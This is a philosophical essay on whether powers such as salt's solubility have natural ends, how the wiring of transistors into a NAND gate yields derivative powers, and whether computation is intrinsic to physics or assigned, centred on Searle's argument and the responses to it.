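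But Platonism does not explain this well either. Oderberg objects that on Tugby's account, salt can be soluble only by standing in some relation to an abstract type, so it is unclear why solubility should count as intrinsic to the salt. Tugby's rough definition of "intrinsic" rules out dependence only on other *particular* things, a restriction Oderberg considers unmotivated. He also asks how a Platonist can distinguish salt that is able to dissolve from salt that is dissolving, since the two types are related in both cases. The Platonist can reply that when salt dissolves, the types also have an instance together, whereas in dry salt there is only the directedness relation. Oderberg answers that this reply uses directedness to identify the relation that was supposed to explain directedness. This seems to be his best objection, because the existence of two abstract types does not explain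 why one is *for* the other.

In his recent book, Tugby treats directedness as basic. He follows Nick Kroll, who holds that to be disposed to do something in certain conditions just is to be in a state directed at the end of doing it in those conditions. Tugby offers Platonism as a way to make this directedness easier to understand, and he quotes Oderberg's phrase "specific indifference" with approval. Tugby and Oderberg therefore both accept premise 2 and think that the end of solubility is dissolving in general. They disagree about whether this general type has to exist apart from its instances.

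### Powers as representations

Bauer agrees with Molnar that powers have real intentionality. Molnar thought this intentionality represents nothing, but Bauer argues that directedness is always a matter of representation, so salt's solubility represents dissolving and carries information about it. He also places intentionality on a continuum that runs from particles to societies. The similarity between salt's directedness at dissolving and a chemist's thought about dissolving would then be more than an analogy.

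This view makes premise 2 more informative but harder to believe. Tugby finds it difficult to see how even a thermostat could represent anything to itself, let alone an electron. He also notes that a belief can be about an object without helping to bring it about, whereas a power, once triggered, tends to produce its manifestation. Oderberg is willing to say that a power "represents" its manifestation if this means only that the manifestation is the power's built-in end, but he thinks the word then adds nothing to "end".

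Oderberg also has an argument that counts against a continuum. Both thoughts and powers have specific indifference, but thinking involves *abstraction*, which means considering a thing in some respects and leaving out others. Fred can think about how birds fly without thinking about how they reproduce, or the reverse, and he is still thinking about birds. Salt, by contrast, can dissolve in this glass or that one, but in water it always dissolves by the same process, in which the water molecules break its ionic bonds. It cannot dissolve the way sugar does, where water molecules separate one sugar molecule from another.

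Oderberg may seem to sort thoughts more coarsely than chemical processes, since he counts all of Fred's thoughts about birds as one kind but dissolving in water and dissolving in alcohol as two. He replies that if we keep dividing the liquids into narrower kinds, we eventually reach kinds in which salt dissolves in only one way, whereas thoughts never reach such a point. Even the thought that Marilyn Monroe is Norma Jeane Mortenson leaves out nearly everything else about her, and a person can go on to think that the identity is surprising or little known. If he is right, salt and Fred differ in kind, although both have ends. Defenders of natural ends have good reason to prefer this result to Bauer's, because it does not require salt to represent anything.

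### The stripped-down notion

Feser (2013), in *The return of final causality*, recommends a paper in which Hoffman defends what he calls the "stripped-down core notion" of final causality in Thomas Aquinas. On this notion, if A is the efficient cause of B, then producing B is the end towards which A points. It does not imply that B is good for A, or that A does anything to overcome obstacles. The Thomistic Institute describes it as the "bare pointing" of a cause towards its characteristic effect or range of effects. Feser (2015) holds that we discover a thing's ends by observing what it tends to do, so we can know that copper tends to conduct electricity without a theory about God's plans.

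Feser and the Thomistic Institute treat this as the lowest of about five levels of finality. Above it are complex inorganic processes such as the water cycle and the rock cycle. *Feser on teleology* (2014), a blog post that passes on Feser's list, illustrates these processes with an example from Oderberg. When magma forms, it may produce igneous rock and also cause some local birds to migrate. The rock is part of the rock cycle but the migration is not, and this does not seem to depend on geologists' interests.

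Plants, animals and human beings relate to their ends in different ways. A plant's roots grow towards water, but the plant feels nothing. An animal feels thirst, and a human being can also think of water *as* water. These differences are large, so evidence of finality at one level is not evidence of it at a higher one.

Feser argues that mistakes in physics do not undermine the basic notion. Aristotle was wrong to think that heavy bodies naturally tend towards the earth in particular, but any correct account of gravity will describe causes with characteristic effects. Feser compares the critic to someone who denies that there are murders because one convicted murderer turned out to be innocent. The comparison is fair up to a point. But if Feser is right, no discovery in physics could count against the basic notion so long as physics describes causes at all, which makes it more important to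 ask what we can learn from the notion.

Koons, in *Design and Teleology*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same starting point. He holds that if a thing has the power to produce E in circumstances C, then going from C to E is one of its natural functions. Electrons have the function of repelling other electrons, and material substances have the function of reaching the temperature of their surroundings. He then uses powers to explain what a thing is *supposed* to do. On his account, a substance is supposed to produce E in C if and only if its nature includes a power to do so.

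The word "supposed" causes trouble when chance is involved. If an atom has both a power to decay and a power not to decay in the same circumstances, then by Koons's definition it is supposed to do both, and it must fail at one. Koons says we can either accept that the atom is in this "unhappy" position or say that the two powers belong to different circumstances, which might both hold at once. But in the second case too, the atom fails to do something it should do.

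It seems odd that an atom would fail at something whether it decays or not. The stripped-down notion allows a power to have a range of effects, so its defender can avoid this by saying that the atom has a single power whose range includes both outcomes. But then the atom is not supposed to produce either outcome in particular. Hoffman's notion therefore does not by itself support Koons's talk of functions, and whether a power can fail at its end at all needs separate treatment.

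### Does "end" add anything to "typical effect"?

Salt that never gets wet is still soluble, so a sceptic would not be quite right to treat "salt has dissolving as an end" as just another way of saying that salt typically dissolves. Some typical effects are also not ends. When salt dissolves in a kitchen it typically seasons food, but solubility is not a power to season food. Tugby quotes a similar example from Feser about the DNA of bears. The DNA makes bears large and furry, which makes them good mascots for football teams, but only the first effect belongs in a description of what the DNA is for.

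However, the word "manifestation" already expresses this. Anyone who believes in powers can say that dissolving is the manifestation of solubility, that it may never happen, and that seasoning soup is a side effect. Calling the manifestation an "end" adds something only if doing so explains something.

Feser's Aquinas argues that directedness explains why a cause has the effect it has. If A were not directed at B, there would be no reason why A produces B rather than some other effect or none. One reader asked under Feser's post why saying that A produces B by nature is more illuminating than saying that B follows A by a law. Another reader answered that "A causes B by nature" is only the *form* of an explanation. If phosphorus produces flame, something in its nature must account for this, and chemists find out what.

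That answer is sensible, but it leaves little for the end to explain in cases like salt and matches. Chemists explain solubility by the charges of the atoms and molecules involved. The appeal to ends is more interesting for powers that no deeper mechanism explains, which may include an electron's power to repel other electrons. A neo-Aristotelian can say that electrons are simply directed by nature at repelling each other.

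But Armstrong's followers have an alternative even at this level. Bird (2025), in a review of Tugby's *Teleology*, points out that wherever a believer in powers sees a power, an opponent can see a categorical property together with a law of nature. The believer says that the earth attracts the moon because of a power that comes with having mass, while the opponent says that mass has no such power in itself and that a law connects it with attraction. Both views explain everything that actually happens. They differ only about other possible worlds, since the opponent thinks mass could have gone with different behaviour under different laws. Bird then asks whether Armstrong's laws would also be directed at ends, because a law too leads from one property to another.

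If laws are directed in this way, one can believe in ends without believing in powers, and the ends may belong to the laws rather than to things like salt. A neo-Aristotelian who wants salt itself to have an end must say that the connection with dissolving is part of salt's nature and that nothing outside the salt imposes it. This claim is substantive, and Armstrong would reject it. It also gives "end" its most defensible meaning in the argument about salt, namely that the limits on what a thing can do come from the thing itself.

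Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, thinks that this is not enough for teleology, the directedness of things towards goals. He denies that Koons's example involves a goal. He argues that an electron's field causes repulsion, but repulsion is not what the field is for, and no electron can repel well or badly. Kodaj grants that we could use "teleology" broadly enough to cover electrons, but he compares this to using "leg" so that dogs have five legs.

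Kodaj's own definition of teleology requires a disposition that is plastic and persistent. A disposition is plastic if it leads to the same result from many starting points, and persistent if the thing that has it corrects its course around obstacles. A hungry rat in a maze meets both conditions, because it finds the food from any entrance and tries another passage if one is blocked. A marble in a bowl meets only the first, because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim but gets stuck if there are barriers inside the bowl. For the *robust* teleology that modern science is said to have abolished, Kodaj adds that the disposition must not reduce to the properties of the thing's parts or of other things.

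Like the marble, a salt crystal has many starting points, since it dissolves whatever its shape and wherever it enters the water. But like the wrapped pane of glass, it does nothing to get past an obstacle such as a coating of wax. Dissolving is therefore not a goal of salt by Kodaj's definition, and the further question about reduction does not arise.

Much of this disagreement is about words. Tugby accepts that electrons have no goals. He calls all powers *end-directed* and suggests reserving *goal-directed* for the plastic and persistent powers of complex systems. If we adopt his vocabulary, Kodaj's objection to Koons becomes a warning not to treat an end as a goal. The warning is useful because phrases such as "natural function" and "for the sake of" suggest goals, and nothing about solubility justifies that suggestion.

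But dissolving could still be salt's end even though it does the salt no good. In one of Kodaj's own examples, Steve sets out to count the blades of grass in his garden for no particular reason. He has a goal, although reaching it is neither good nor bad. If even a goal does not have to be good for anything, the more modest kind of end that salt might have does not have to be either.

An end in this modest sense is a limit that a thing's nature sets on what it can do, even if it never does it. Carrying current could be such an end for silicon. But by Oderberg's definition, whether the current runs a radio or puts the word "cat" on a display is presumably a mere circumstance, like whether salt dissolves in a glass or a bucket. If anything in a classifier chip has sorting cats as a natural end, that end would have to come from some power that plain silicon lacks.

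## What arrangement adds to the powers of materials

A working chip does many things that a lump of silicon cannot. These extra abilities probably come from the way engineers arrange the materials. Even a very small part of a chip shows what arrangement contributes.

### From silicon to a gate

Pure silicon conducts poorly at room temperature because bonds between neighbouring atoms hold nearly all of its outer electrons in place. Manufacturers make it conduct better by doping, which means replacing a small fraction of the silicon atoms with atoms of another element. Phosphorus makes n-type silicon because it has five outer electrons where silicon has four, and the fifth can move through the crystal. Boron has only three, which leaves a hole that electrons from nearby bonds can fill one after another, so that the hole seems to move. Silicon doped this way is called p-type. Both types have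 the power to conduct before anyone wires them into a circuit, and a voltage across the crystal triggers it.

In a transistor, a voltage in one place controls a current in another. A common design has two regions of n-type silicon set in p-type silicon. A thin layer of insulating oxide covers the strip between the regions, with a metal plate on top. While the voltage on the plate is low, the strip has hardly any free electrons, so almost no current can cross it. When the voltage rises above a threshold, often around half a volt, the plate's electric field pulls enough electrons to the surface of the strip to connect the two regions. Current then flows if there is also a voltage between them.

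This involves the electrons' power to be attracted by positive charge, the oxide's power to block a current but not an electric field, and the silicon's conductivity. Arrangement contributes distance and position. If the plate were a millimetre above the strip, instead of a few millionths of a millimetre, half a volt on the plate would have almost no effect.

Swapping the two types of silicon gives a p-type transistor, which conducts when the voltage on its plate is low and blocks current when the voltage is high.

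Four transistors make a gate. Two n-type transistors form a chain from the output wire to ground, so current can pass only if both conduct. Two p-type transistors sit side by side between the output and the power supply, so current can pass if either conducts. Each of the two input wires runs to the plates of one n-type and one p-type transistor.

| Input A | Input B | Chain to ground | Paths to the supply | Output |
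|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Blocks | Both conduct | High |
| Low | High | Blocks | One conducts | High |
| High | Low | Blocks | One conducts | High |
| High | High | Conducts | Both block | Low |

The output is low only when both inputs are high. Engineers call this circuit a NAND gate, a name that comes from reading the voltages as symbols, but the table lists only voltmeter readings. Each transistor still conducts or blocks according to the voltage on its plate, and the input voltages are the triggers. The wiring determines which voltage reaches which plate and where current can flow. Wiring the n-type transistors side by side and the p-type ones in a chain gives a circuit with the same four transistors whose output is high only when both inputs are low.

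### Does wiring only channel existing powers?

Perhaps the wiring adds no power and only selects and channels the powers that the materials already have. Oderberg's account of directedness suggests this, because he counts the arrangement of a thing's parts, along with its shape and size, among the properties that are not directed at anything. The position of a wire is not *for* a low voltage in the way that solubility is for dissolving.

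A property that is not directed at anything can still give a thing a power. Oderberg's example is a square piece of wood, which can fit into a gap in a floor because it is square. He warns against confusing the shape with the power but accepts that the wood has both. Similarly, a gate's layout might not be directed at anything and still give the gate a power.

Feser holds that a computer's powers are reducible, like those of Tarzan's hammock, which come from the vines and Tarzan's intention. Feser (2011) adds that even a hammock made from dead vines, which no longer grow out of shape, has only an accidental form. Dead vines naturally tend to be durable, but durability makes them useful for many things besides hammocks. Likewise, silicon's conductivity is as useful in a solar panel as in a logic gate.

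The vines and knots of Tarzan's hammock hold a person up. Tarzan's intention explains only why the vines were tied in a certain way, and perhaps why the result counts as a hammock. Feser also discusses vines that have grown into the shape of a hammock by chance. He denies that they form a substance, but presumably a person could lie on them. Similarly, if four transistors came together by chance with the right connections, their output would still be low only when both inputs were high.

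To explain the voltages, we therefore have to mention the arrangement but not the intention. Feser could probably accept this. In his 2023 post, he says that Tarzan has to tie and prune the vines in certain ways to give them the power to support an adult. He seems to regard this as a real power of the tied vines. If so, calling it reducible means that it exists and is explained by the parts and their arrangement.

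### Molnar on derivative powers

Molnar (2003), in *Powers*, calls this kind of power *derivative*. A power of a complex object is derivative if the object has it because of the powers of its constituents and the special relations between them. Molnar adapted the definition from the philosopher C. D. Broad, who also required the constituents to exercise their powers in other circumstances. Molnar dropped this condition because it concerns, at most, how we find out about the powers.

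The special relations must be real physical relations, which typically involve a transfer of energy or another conserved quantity between the parts. Four transistors in the same box are related in many ways, but none of these relations makes them a gate. Wires provide the right kind of relation by letting charge flow from one transistor to another.

Molnar counts solubility and electrical conductivity as derivative powers. If he is right, the gate's power is derivative, but so is the conductivity of the silicon it is made of. The gate differs from a plain bar of doped silicon because each half of the bar conducts, as the whole bar does, but no single transistor has an output that is low only when two inputs are high. Molnar calls a property *collective* when it belongs to a whole but not to its constituents.

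He also thinks that deriving a power from other powers explains it without getting rid of it, and that this makes the power more useful in explanations. An engineer who says that the output fell because the gate lowers it when both inputs are high has given a correct explanation, and being able to describe the transistors as well would make it a better one.

It is less clear how the gate's power relates to the transistors' powers. Molnar defines derivation in terms of dependence: one thing depends on another if its own nature prevents it from existing without the other. This suggests that the gate's power exists in addition to the transistors' powers. But once the transistors have connected the output to ground, an additional power seems to have nothing left to do.

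Elsewhere Molnar says that the power of a whole is identical to the powers its parts exercise jointly, since powers directed at exactly the same thing are the same power. This avoids an extra power that does nothing, but it is hard to see how one power could be identical to several. Each transistor's power is directed at conducting when the voltage on its own plate is right, and none is directed, by itself, at the pattern in the table.

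On a more modest reading, the gate's having its power *just is* the four transistors' having their powers and being connected in this way. It is still true that the gate can lower its output, and the wiring is part of what makes this true, but there is no additional power that needs its own causal role. Molnar might not have accepted this reading, but it keeps what is useful in his account.

Some philosophers would still object that a gate is too large to have powers. Bird has questioned whether there are powers outside physics and some parts of biology, and John Heil argues that composite objects have no properties of their own. These doubts apply equally to a salt crystal's solubility, so they do little to help a neo-Aristotelian who believes that salt has real powers but a gate does not.

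### Wholes with new powers

Neo-Aristotelians can accept that the gate's power is derivative but deny that this is true of everything. Koons (2014), in *Staunch vs. Faint-Hearted Hylomorphism*, calls a whole *wholly grounded* if all its powers come from the powers of its parts together with their spatial relations. If every whole were like this, nothing with parts would have any fundamental powers. Koons thinks that substances such as living things have fundamental powers that are emergent, meaning that the parts and their relations cannot account for them. He regards artifacts such as statues as accidental unities, whose parts have acquired new relations to each other but no new nature.

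One of Koons's reasons concerns a person standing on a scale. If the person and the person's particles can each move the pointer, there seem to be too many causes. Koons suggests that when matter becomes part of a substance, some of its powers may pass to the whole, so that the person's weight is the only cause. On the view he prefers, the whole also depends on its parts, because their cooperation keeps it in existence.

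Nothing like this seems to happen in a gate, where each transistor keeps its own power to conduct. An engineer can measure the threshold of a single transistor, connect the transistor to others, and use the same measurement to predict what the circuit will do.

Emergent powers may be more plausible at a lower level, in the crystal. In *Knowing Nature*, Koons contrasts a book, which burns because its pages burn, with a pair of entangled particles. Quantum theory gives the pair a joint state that does not follow from the properties of each particle and the distance between them. Koons thinks this kind of holism is the rule in nature rather than the exception.

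Conduction in silicon also depends on how electrons behave in a crystal of many atoms. Removing an electron from an isolated phosphorus atom takes about 10.5 electronvolts, but freeing the fifth electron of a phosphorus atom inside a silicon crystal takes only about 0.045. The phosphorus atom may therefore be an example of a part whose powers change when it joins a whole. Molnar could reply that the surrounding silicon atoms account for the difference. Even if he is wrong, the new power would belong to the doped silicon, and the wiring would add only derivative powers.

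Entanglement also shows that something can have new powers without having a natural origin. Physicists produce entangled pairs on purpose. If a pair has a power that its particles cannot account for, it has that power whether or not someone prepared it in a laboratory.

Eleonore Stump, an interpreter of Aquinas, defines emergence in a way that might separate substances from artifacts more generally. According to Rooney (2023), in *The Problem of Thomistic Parts*, Stump calls a whole emergent if its properties and powers are not simply the sum of those its constituents have individually, outside the whole. She thinks artifacts are only the sum of their parts. Marmodoro and Page (2016), in *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts*, object that many things that are not substances have properties or functions that their parts individually lack, because of how they are structured. The gate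 is an example, since no transistor on its own behaves as the table describes.

Rooney replies that Stump is comparing the whole with the things that could come to compose it, not with the parts it actually has. On Aquinas's view these are different, because matter changes its kind when it becomes part of a substance. Strictly speaking, a corpse has no eyes, only things that resemble the eyes of a living person.

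This helps to explain what is special about substances, but the comparison alone does not exclude the gate. The powers of four unwired transistors do not add up to the gate's behaviour either. The gate therefore passes Stump's test unless we may take account of the parts' connections when adding up their powers, in which case the gate is no more than the sum of its parts. The claim that an organism changes what kind of thing its parts are does separate it from the gate, because a transistor is the same kind of thing before and after somebody wires it up.

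Koslicki (2018) observes in *Artifacts* that artifacts appear to be just as highly structured as the members of natural kinds, so structure alone will not distinguish the two. People make doped silicon for a purpose, much as a chemist might make water, yet its conductivity seems as natural as that of any other crystal. The fact that somebody arranged the atoms is therefore a poor reason to deny that the resulting material has a power.

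### What an exact duplicate would share

The gate also needs a power supply and something to set its inputs, so its behaviour may belong partly to its surroundings. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions depend on surroundings. She calls a disposition *extrinsic* if an object has it but a perfect duplicate might not, as Park (2017) explains in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*. For example, a key's power to open a particular door is extrinsic because it depends on the lock.

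The chemist Robert Boyle made a similar point with locks and keys in 1666. When someone makes a key to fit an existing lock, Boyle thought, both objects gain a new capacity, although each remains the same piece of iron, with the same shape as before. Molnar asks why the key opens this lock and not others. It does so because their shapes match, and each object has its shape regardless of the other. Even if the power to open the door depends on a relation between the key and the lock, that relation depends on properties each has on its own.

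Molnar goes further and conjectures that all genuine powers are intrinsic, and that only our descriptions of them are extrinsic. A compass needle, for example, can show where north is. If the earth's magnetic field reversed, the needle would no longer do this in the usual way, but it would react to magnetic fields exactly as before. We speak of its power to show north because north interests us. Molnar admits that philosophical argument cannot prove the conjecture and that any support would have to come from science.

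The gate differs from the key whether McKitrick or Molnar is right. An exact duplicate of the gate would have the same four transistors and the same wires between them, so it would produce the same outputs given the same supply and inputs. The supply is one of the conditions the gate needs to manifest its power, as salt needs water to dissolve. A gate without a supply still has its power, just as dry salt is still soluble.

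The result is different for a single transistor. When one input of the gate is already high, one of the n-type transistors can lower the output if the voltage on its own plate rises. A duplicate of that transistor outside the circuit could not do so, because it would have no output wire to act on. The power to lower this output is therefore extrinsic to the transistor, but it is intrinsic to the gate as a whole because the gate includes the wiring.

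Martin's electrical wire illustrates the same point, because the ability that the dead wire lacks belongs to the wire and the sensing device together.

A thing's use is easier to change than its powers. Koslicki asks whether someone could turn a piece of driftwood into a bench just by putting it to that use, without physically working the wood. If so, a bench may have an exact duplicate that is not a bench, though both could support a sitter equally well. But nobody can turn four loose transistors into a working gate just by deciding to use them as one.

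The gate's response to voltages is therefore a real power of the device, even though people arranged the parts. The gate has this power while its inputs are low, loses it if someone changes the connections, and would have it if the same arrangement had come about by accident. The parts and their connections completely explain the power. This does not make the power less real, though it may matter for whether the gate has ends of its own.

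The same is true of the cat-sorting chip, which contains many gates. When the chip is switched on, a given pattern of voltages from the camera produces a given pattern at its output pins, partly because of the trained weights in its memory. The chip keeps this power while it sits unused in a drawer, even if everyone has forgotten what it was for. But its ability to make the word "cat" appear also depends on the display. If someone connected an exact duplicate of the chip to a motor instead, the same output voltages might open a cat flap.

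## Whether computation is in the physics or assigned to it

A gate that lowers its output when both inputs are high has a real power, even though an engineer wired it together. Engineers also say that it *computes* a logical function called NAND. This may be a further fact about the gate, or only a way people interpret its voltages. If it is only an interpretation, what a computer computes cannot be among the natural ends of its materials.

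### Searle's argument

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, was attacking cognitivism, the view that the brain is a digital computer, but his argument applies to any object:

1. Computation is by definition the manipulation of symbols according to their syntax, which means their form and not their meaning.
2. No physical property makes something a symbol, or makes two things the same symbol.
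3. So syntax is not intrinsic to physics. Something is a symbol only if someone treats it as one.
4. So nobody can discover that an object is, in itself, a computer. People can only assign a computational interpretation to it.

Premise 1 goes back to Alan Turing, who imagined a machine that moves along a tape and changes 0s to 1s, or 1s to 0s, by following a list of instructions. Since there are no literal 0s and 1s inside a laptop, Searle says we have to look for something that we could *treat* as 0s and 1s.

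Searle supports premise 2 by pointing out how many different things can play this part. Ned Block described gates that use 4 volts for one digit and 7 volts for the other, and gates that use cats, mice and cheese. Zenon Pylyshyn thought that trained pigeons could carry out a computation by pecking. Carburettors can also be made of different materials, such as brass or steel, but a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits what it can be made of. Searle thinks that a silicon computer and a pigeon computer share no such effect, and that all they have in common is that we can describe both with the same symbols.

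This leads to two challenges. The first, the *triviality argument*, is that if an object computes whenever somebody can describe it with 0s and 1s, then everything computes. In Searle's example, the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor, and a big enough wall would be running every program.

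The *observer-relativity argument* does not depend on the wall example. Searle thought that a better definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between the states of a program, but that somebody would still have to treat the remaining objects' states as symbols. He compared computers to chairs. A rock may be shaped like a chair, but it functions as one only if someone uses it or regards it as a chair.

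Searle argues that breaking a computation into smaller steps does not make it physical. A computer can multiply six by eight by adding six to itself seven times, and it can do each addition in binary, so it only changes 0s and 1s. Some cognitivists concede that the multiplication depends on an observer but insist that the circuit really does manipulate 0s and 1s. Searle answers that the 0s and 1s depend on an observer just as much. A single gate is enough to test this answer.

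### One gate, two truth tables

The table below lists the voltages of the gate from the discussion of arrangement, followed by two ways of writing them as digits.

| Input A | Input B | Output | High means 1 (NAND) | High means 0 (NOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | 0, 0 → 1 | 1, 1 → 0 |
| Low | High | High | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| High | Low | High | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| High | High | Low | 1, 1 → 0 | 0, 0 → 1 |

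If high voltage means 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, which is the function NAND ("not and"). If high voltage means 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 0, which is NOR ("not or"). The transistors' powers and connections determine all the voltages, but not which voltage means 1. Searle is therefore right that the problem remains for the simplest operations.

However, relabelling has limits. An engineer could choose a separate convention for each of the three wires, which gives eight labellings and eight different functions, including AND and OR. But there are sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs, and no labelling makes the gate compute the other eight. "Exclusive or", for example, is 1 when exactly one input is 1, so its output is 1 in two rows and 0 in the other two. The gate's output is high in three rows and low in one, and relabelling the voltages cannot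 turn that into an even split. Finding WordStar in a wall requires much more freedom, because we have to choose the labels to fit whatever the molecules happened to do.

Labels make a difference in arithmetic too. A half adder is a small circuit that adds two binary digits, with one output for the units and one for the twos. *Pondering computation in the real world*, a forum post, describes a thought experiment that swaps the labels on the circuit's red and green lights. If the lights show the units and the twos, then after the swap 0 + 1 comes out as 2, and 1 + 1 comes out as 1. We could instead keep the lights' original labels and let high voltage mean 0 rather than 1 on every wire. The circuit would then compute *a* + *b* + 1 instead of *a* + *b*, although the electrons move as before.

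### Does the label depend on an observer?

Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, thinks Searle noticed something important but described it badly. Whether a chip computes depends on what its designers did when they matched each binary digit with a kind of electronic state. It does not depend on anyone observing the chip, and the chip would go on computing even if everyone came to believe that it didn't. The designers' choice was arbitrary only in that other consistent choices would have worked equally well.

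Preston compares this to money. Whether a piece of paper is a banknote is an objective matter, but it depends on whether a central bank has given such pieces of paper that status. He therefore speaks of *assignment-dependence* instead of observer-relativity. In his view, machines literally compute, but natural science could not discover this. Physicists and biologists do not think that the properties of the systems they study depend on someone labelling those systems' states.

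On Preston's view, a classifier chip forgotten in a drawer is still a computer, because its designers already assigned it a computation. The hammock example left this open. The view also implies that two identical gates could compute different functions if their makers followed opposite conventions. That seems acceptable, since two countries could print identical banknotes with different values.

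Preston also finds a gap between premises 2 and 3 of Searle's argument. A property can fall outside physics without depending on how anyone treats the thing that has it. Physics has no concept of a pump, but a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it. So even if syntax is not a physical property, it might still be intrinsic to some things, as pumping is to hearts.

White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, thinks that Searle's examples are really about intensionality, in which replacing one description of a thing with another can change whether a statement is true, as happens in reports of belief. "The gate with high as 1" and "the gate with high as 0" refer to the same object, but only the first phrase implies that the object computes NAND. White argues that science has many such cases, most of which have nothing to do with observers. When physicists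 predict that an ice cube will melt, they ignore the individual molecules and use quantities such as temperature and pressure. They choose these quantities because they are interested in them, but the ice would melt anyway.

DNA is White's most relevant example. Cells build proteins by reading the bases in DNA three at a time, and each triple stands for a particular amino acid. White says that nothing about a triple itself requires it to stand for that amino acid rather than another. But once some scheme had arisen by accident, there were good reasons for it to persist. The pairing of triples with amino acids is arbitrary in much the same way as the pairing of high voltage with 1, although nobody assigned it.

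White seems right that depending on a description is different from depending on an observer. Once we specify that high means 1, it is a physical fact that the gate computes NAND. But asking which function the gate computes without specifying a labelling amounts to asking which labelling is right. In a cell, the machinery that reads DNA settles the equivalent question by attaching one amino acid rather than another. Nothing settles it for a gate lying on a bench, so the answer has to come from a history like the one Preston describes or from whatever somebody connects to the gate.

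### Excluding the wall

Searle's wall seems to run WordStar only on a very permissive view of implementation, the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces this view, the *simple mapping account*, to Hilary Putnam. On this account, a system implements a computation if we can match its physical states with the computation's states so that, whenever the computation would go from one state to another, the system goes from a state matching the first to a state matching the second. The account puts no limit on how we match the states.

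The encyclopedia's example is a rock in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we let T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 for 1, the rock has produced the sequence 0101. It then seems to implement a device that keeps switching its output between 0 and 1. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, accepts the simple mapping account and its consequence that whether a system implements a computation depends on an observer ascribing the computation to it. Most other philosophers in this debate have looked for a stricter account.

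David Chalmers requires the physical states to *cause* one another in the pattern that the computation specifies. The pattern must therefore cover what the system would have done in other states, as well as what it did. WordStar would have shown a different letter if the user had pressed a different key, but matching the molecules' actual movements to one run of the program does not ensure that they would have followed the program in that case too. Chalmers also requires separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the system. The gate passes both tests because its inputs and output are separate wires, and each row of its table is true even if nobody ever tries that combination of inputs.

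Colin Klein proposed in 2008 that to implement a computation is to have a disposition. When a system is in a physical state that matches one state of the computation, it must be disposed to change to the state that matches the next. This is the most natural account for someone who believes in powers, because it explains the gate's computing by the same power that lowers its output.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rock fails both Chalmers's and Klein's tests because the sun warms it, and being at T does not cause it to reach T+1. But a rock does have a power to become warmer in sunlight, and a believer in powers could treat the sun as a condition for manifesting that power, as the power supply is for the gate. The rock must therefore fail to compute for some other reason.

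Piccinini and Neal Anderson offer a better diagnosis in a 2024 book, which Kersten reviews in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation* (2026). Their *robust mapping account* has three main conditions. Physical states must match the states of the computation, and every step of the computation must correspond to a lawful physical change. Each physical state must also carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it matches.

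The rock fails the condition about information. Someone who knows only that the device is at 0 knows that 1 comes next. Someone who knows that the rock is at T+2 also knows that this is the second 0, so the temperature gives more information about the computation than the state 0 does. A gate meets the condition. Inputs of 4.9 and 5.1 volts might both count as high, and knowing which of the two it is would not help anyone predict the output. Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini use the same condition against a more sophisticated argument, inspired by Chalmers, that everything computes everything. The mapping in that argument meets their other two conditions, and they call such descriptions "weak".

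Piccinini's earlier *mechanistic account* excludes the wall in another way. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing something according to a rule, where the rule depends only on differences between portions of what is processed. Such a rule is medium-independent, meaning that the same rule can apply to voltages, water levels or the positions of cogs, provided that the material allows enough different states and the parts are organised in the right way. Rocks and walls do not have parts with this function, so they do not compute at all. On the accounts of Chalmers and Klein, by contrast, nearly everything still computes *something*, because everything has some causal structure, but this result is much less troubling than the conclusion that a wall runs WordStar.

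Wolpert and Korbel (2026), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, propose a general framework that defines a system's computation by maps between how the system changes over time and how an abstract machine does. According to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, they want to compare "constructed" computers, such as phones, with natural systems that compute though nobody built them. In the institute's account, Wolpert describes the aim as identifying "what computation(s)" an arbitrary system performs. The plural is appropriate because one map takes the gate's voltages to NAND and another takes them to NOR.

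### Which labels are the right ones?

All of these accounts except simple mapping help with triviality, but none settles whether the gate computes NAND or NOR. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 doesn't change the gate's causal relations or dispositions. It also doesn't change the information in each voltage, so both descriptions meet Anderson and Piccinini's three conditions. Medium independence makes the problem easier to see, because if we can't mention voltages, we can say only that the gate has two kinds of state, P and Q, and that its output is Q exactly when both inputs are P.

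A defender of these accounts can reply that this rule about P and Q *is* the computation, and that NAND and NOR are two ways of writing it down. Computation would then be fully present in the gate. *Computation as Organisation* (2026) goes further and identifies computation with the organisation of matter, so that symbols and representations are no longer needed to connect the two. The drawback of this reply is that a half adder does not, in itself, add, because its rule fits *a* + *b* and *a* + *b* + 1 equally well.

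Those who want to say that the half adder really adds can instead treat representation as part of computing. Jerry Fodor's slogan for this view was "no computation without representation". *When does a control system compute?* (2026) describes computing as a cycle and gives the example of adding the binary numbers 01 and 10. A user encodes the numbers as physical states of the machine, the machine changes according to physical laws, and the user reads the final state as 11. Debugging means making sure that the answer matches the abstract sum, and it can involve the encoding and the reading as well as the machine. On this view the right labels are the ones used in the cycle, but a computation then includes more than what happens in the circuit.

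According to Kersten, Anderson and Piccinini's fourth criterion is that a computational description is "strong" only if an agent can also use the system for a computational purpose. This separates laptops from many natural systems, but an engineer can use the gate for NAND or for NOR, so the criterion does not determine which label applies either.

The choice between these views is partly a choice about how to use the word "compute", since the physical facts are the same on either view. A gate's pattern of responses does not depend on any observer, but people assign the digits and whatever the digits stand for. Searle's conclusion is correct about digits but incorrect, or at least unproven, if "computation" can mean the pattern.

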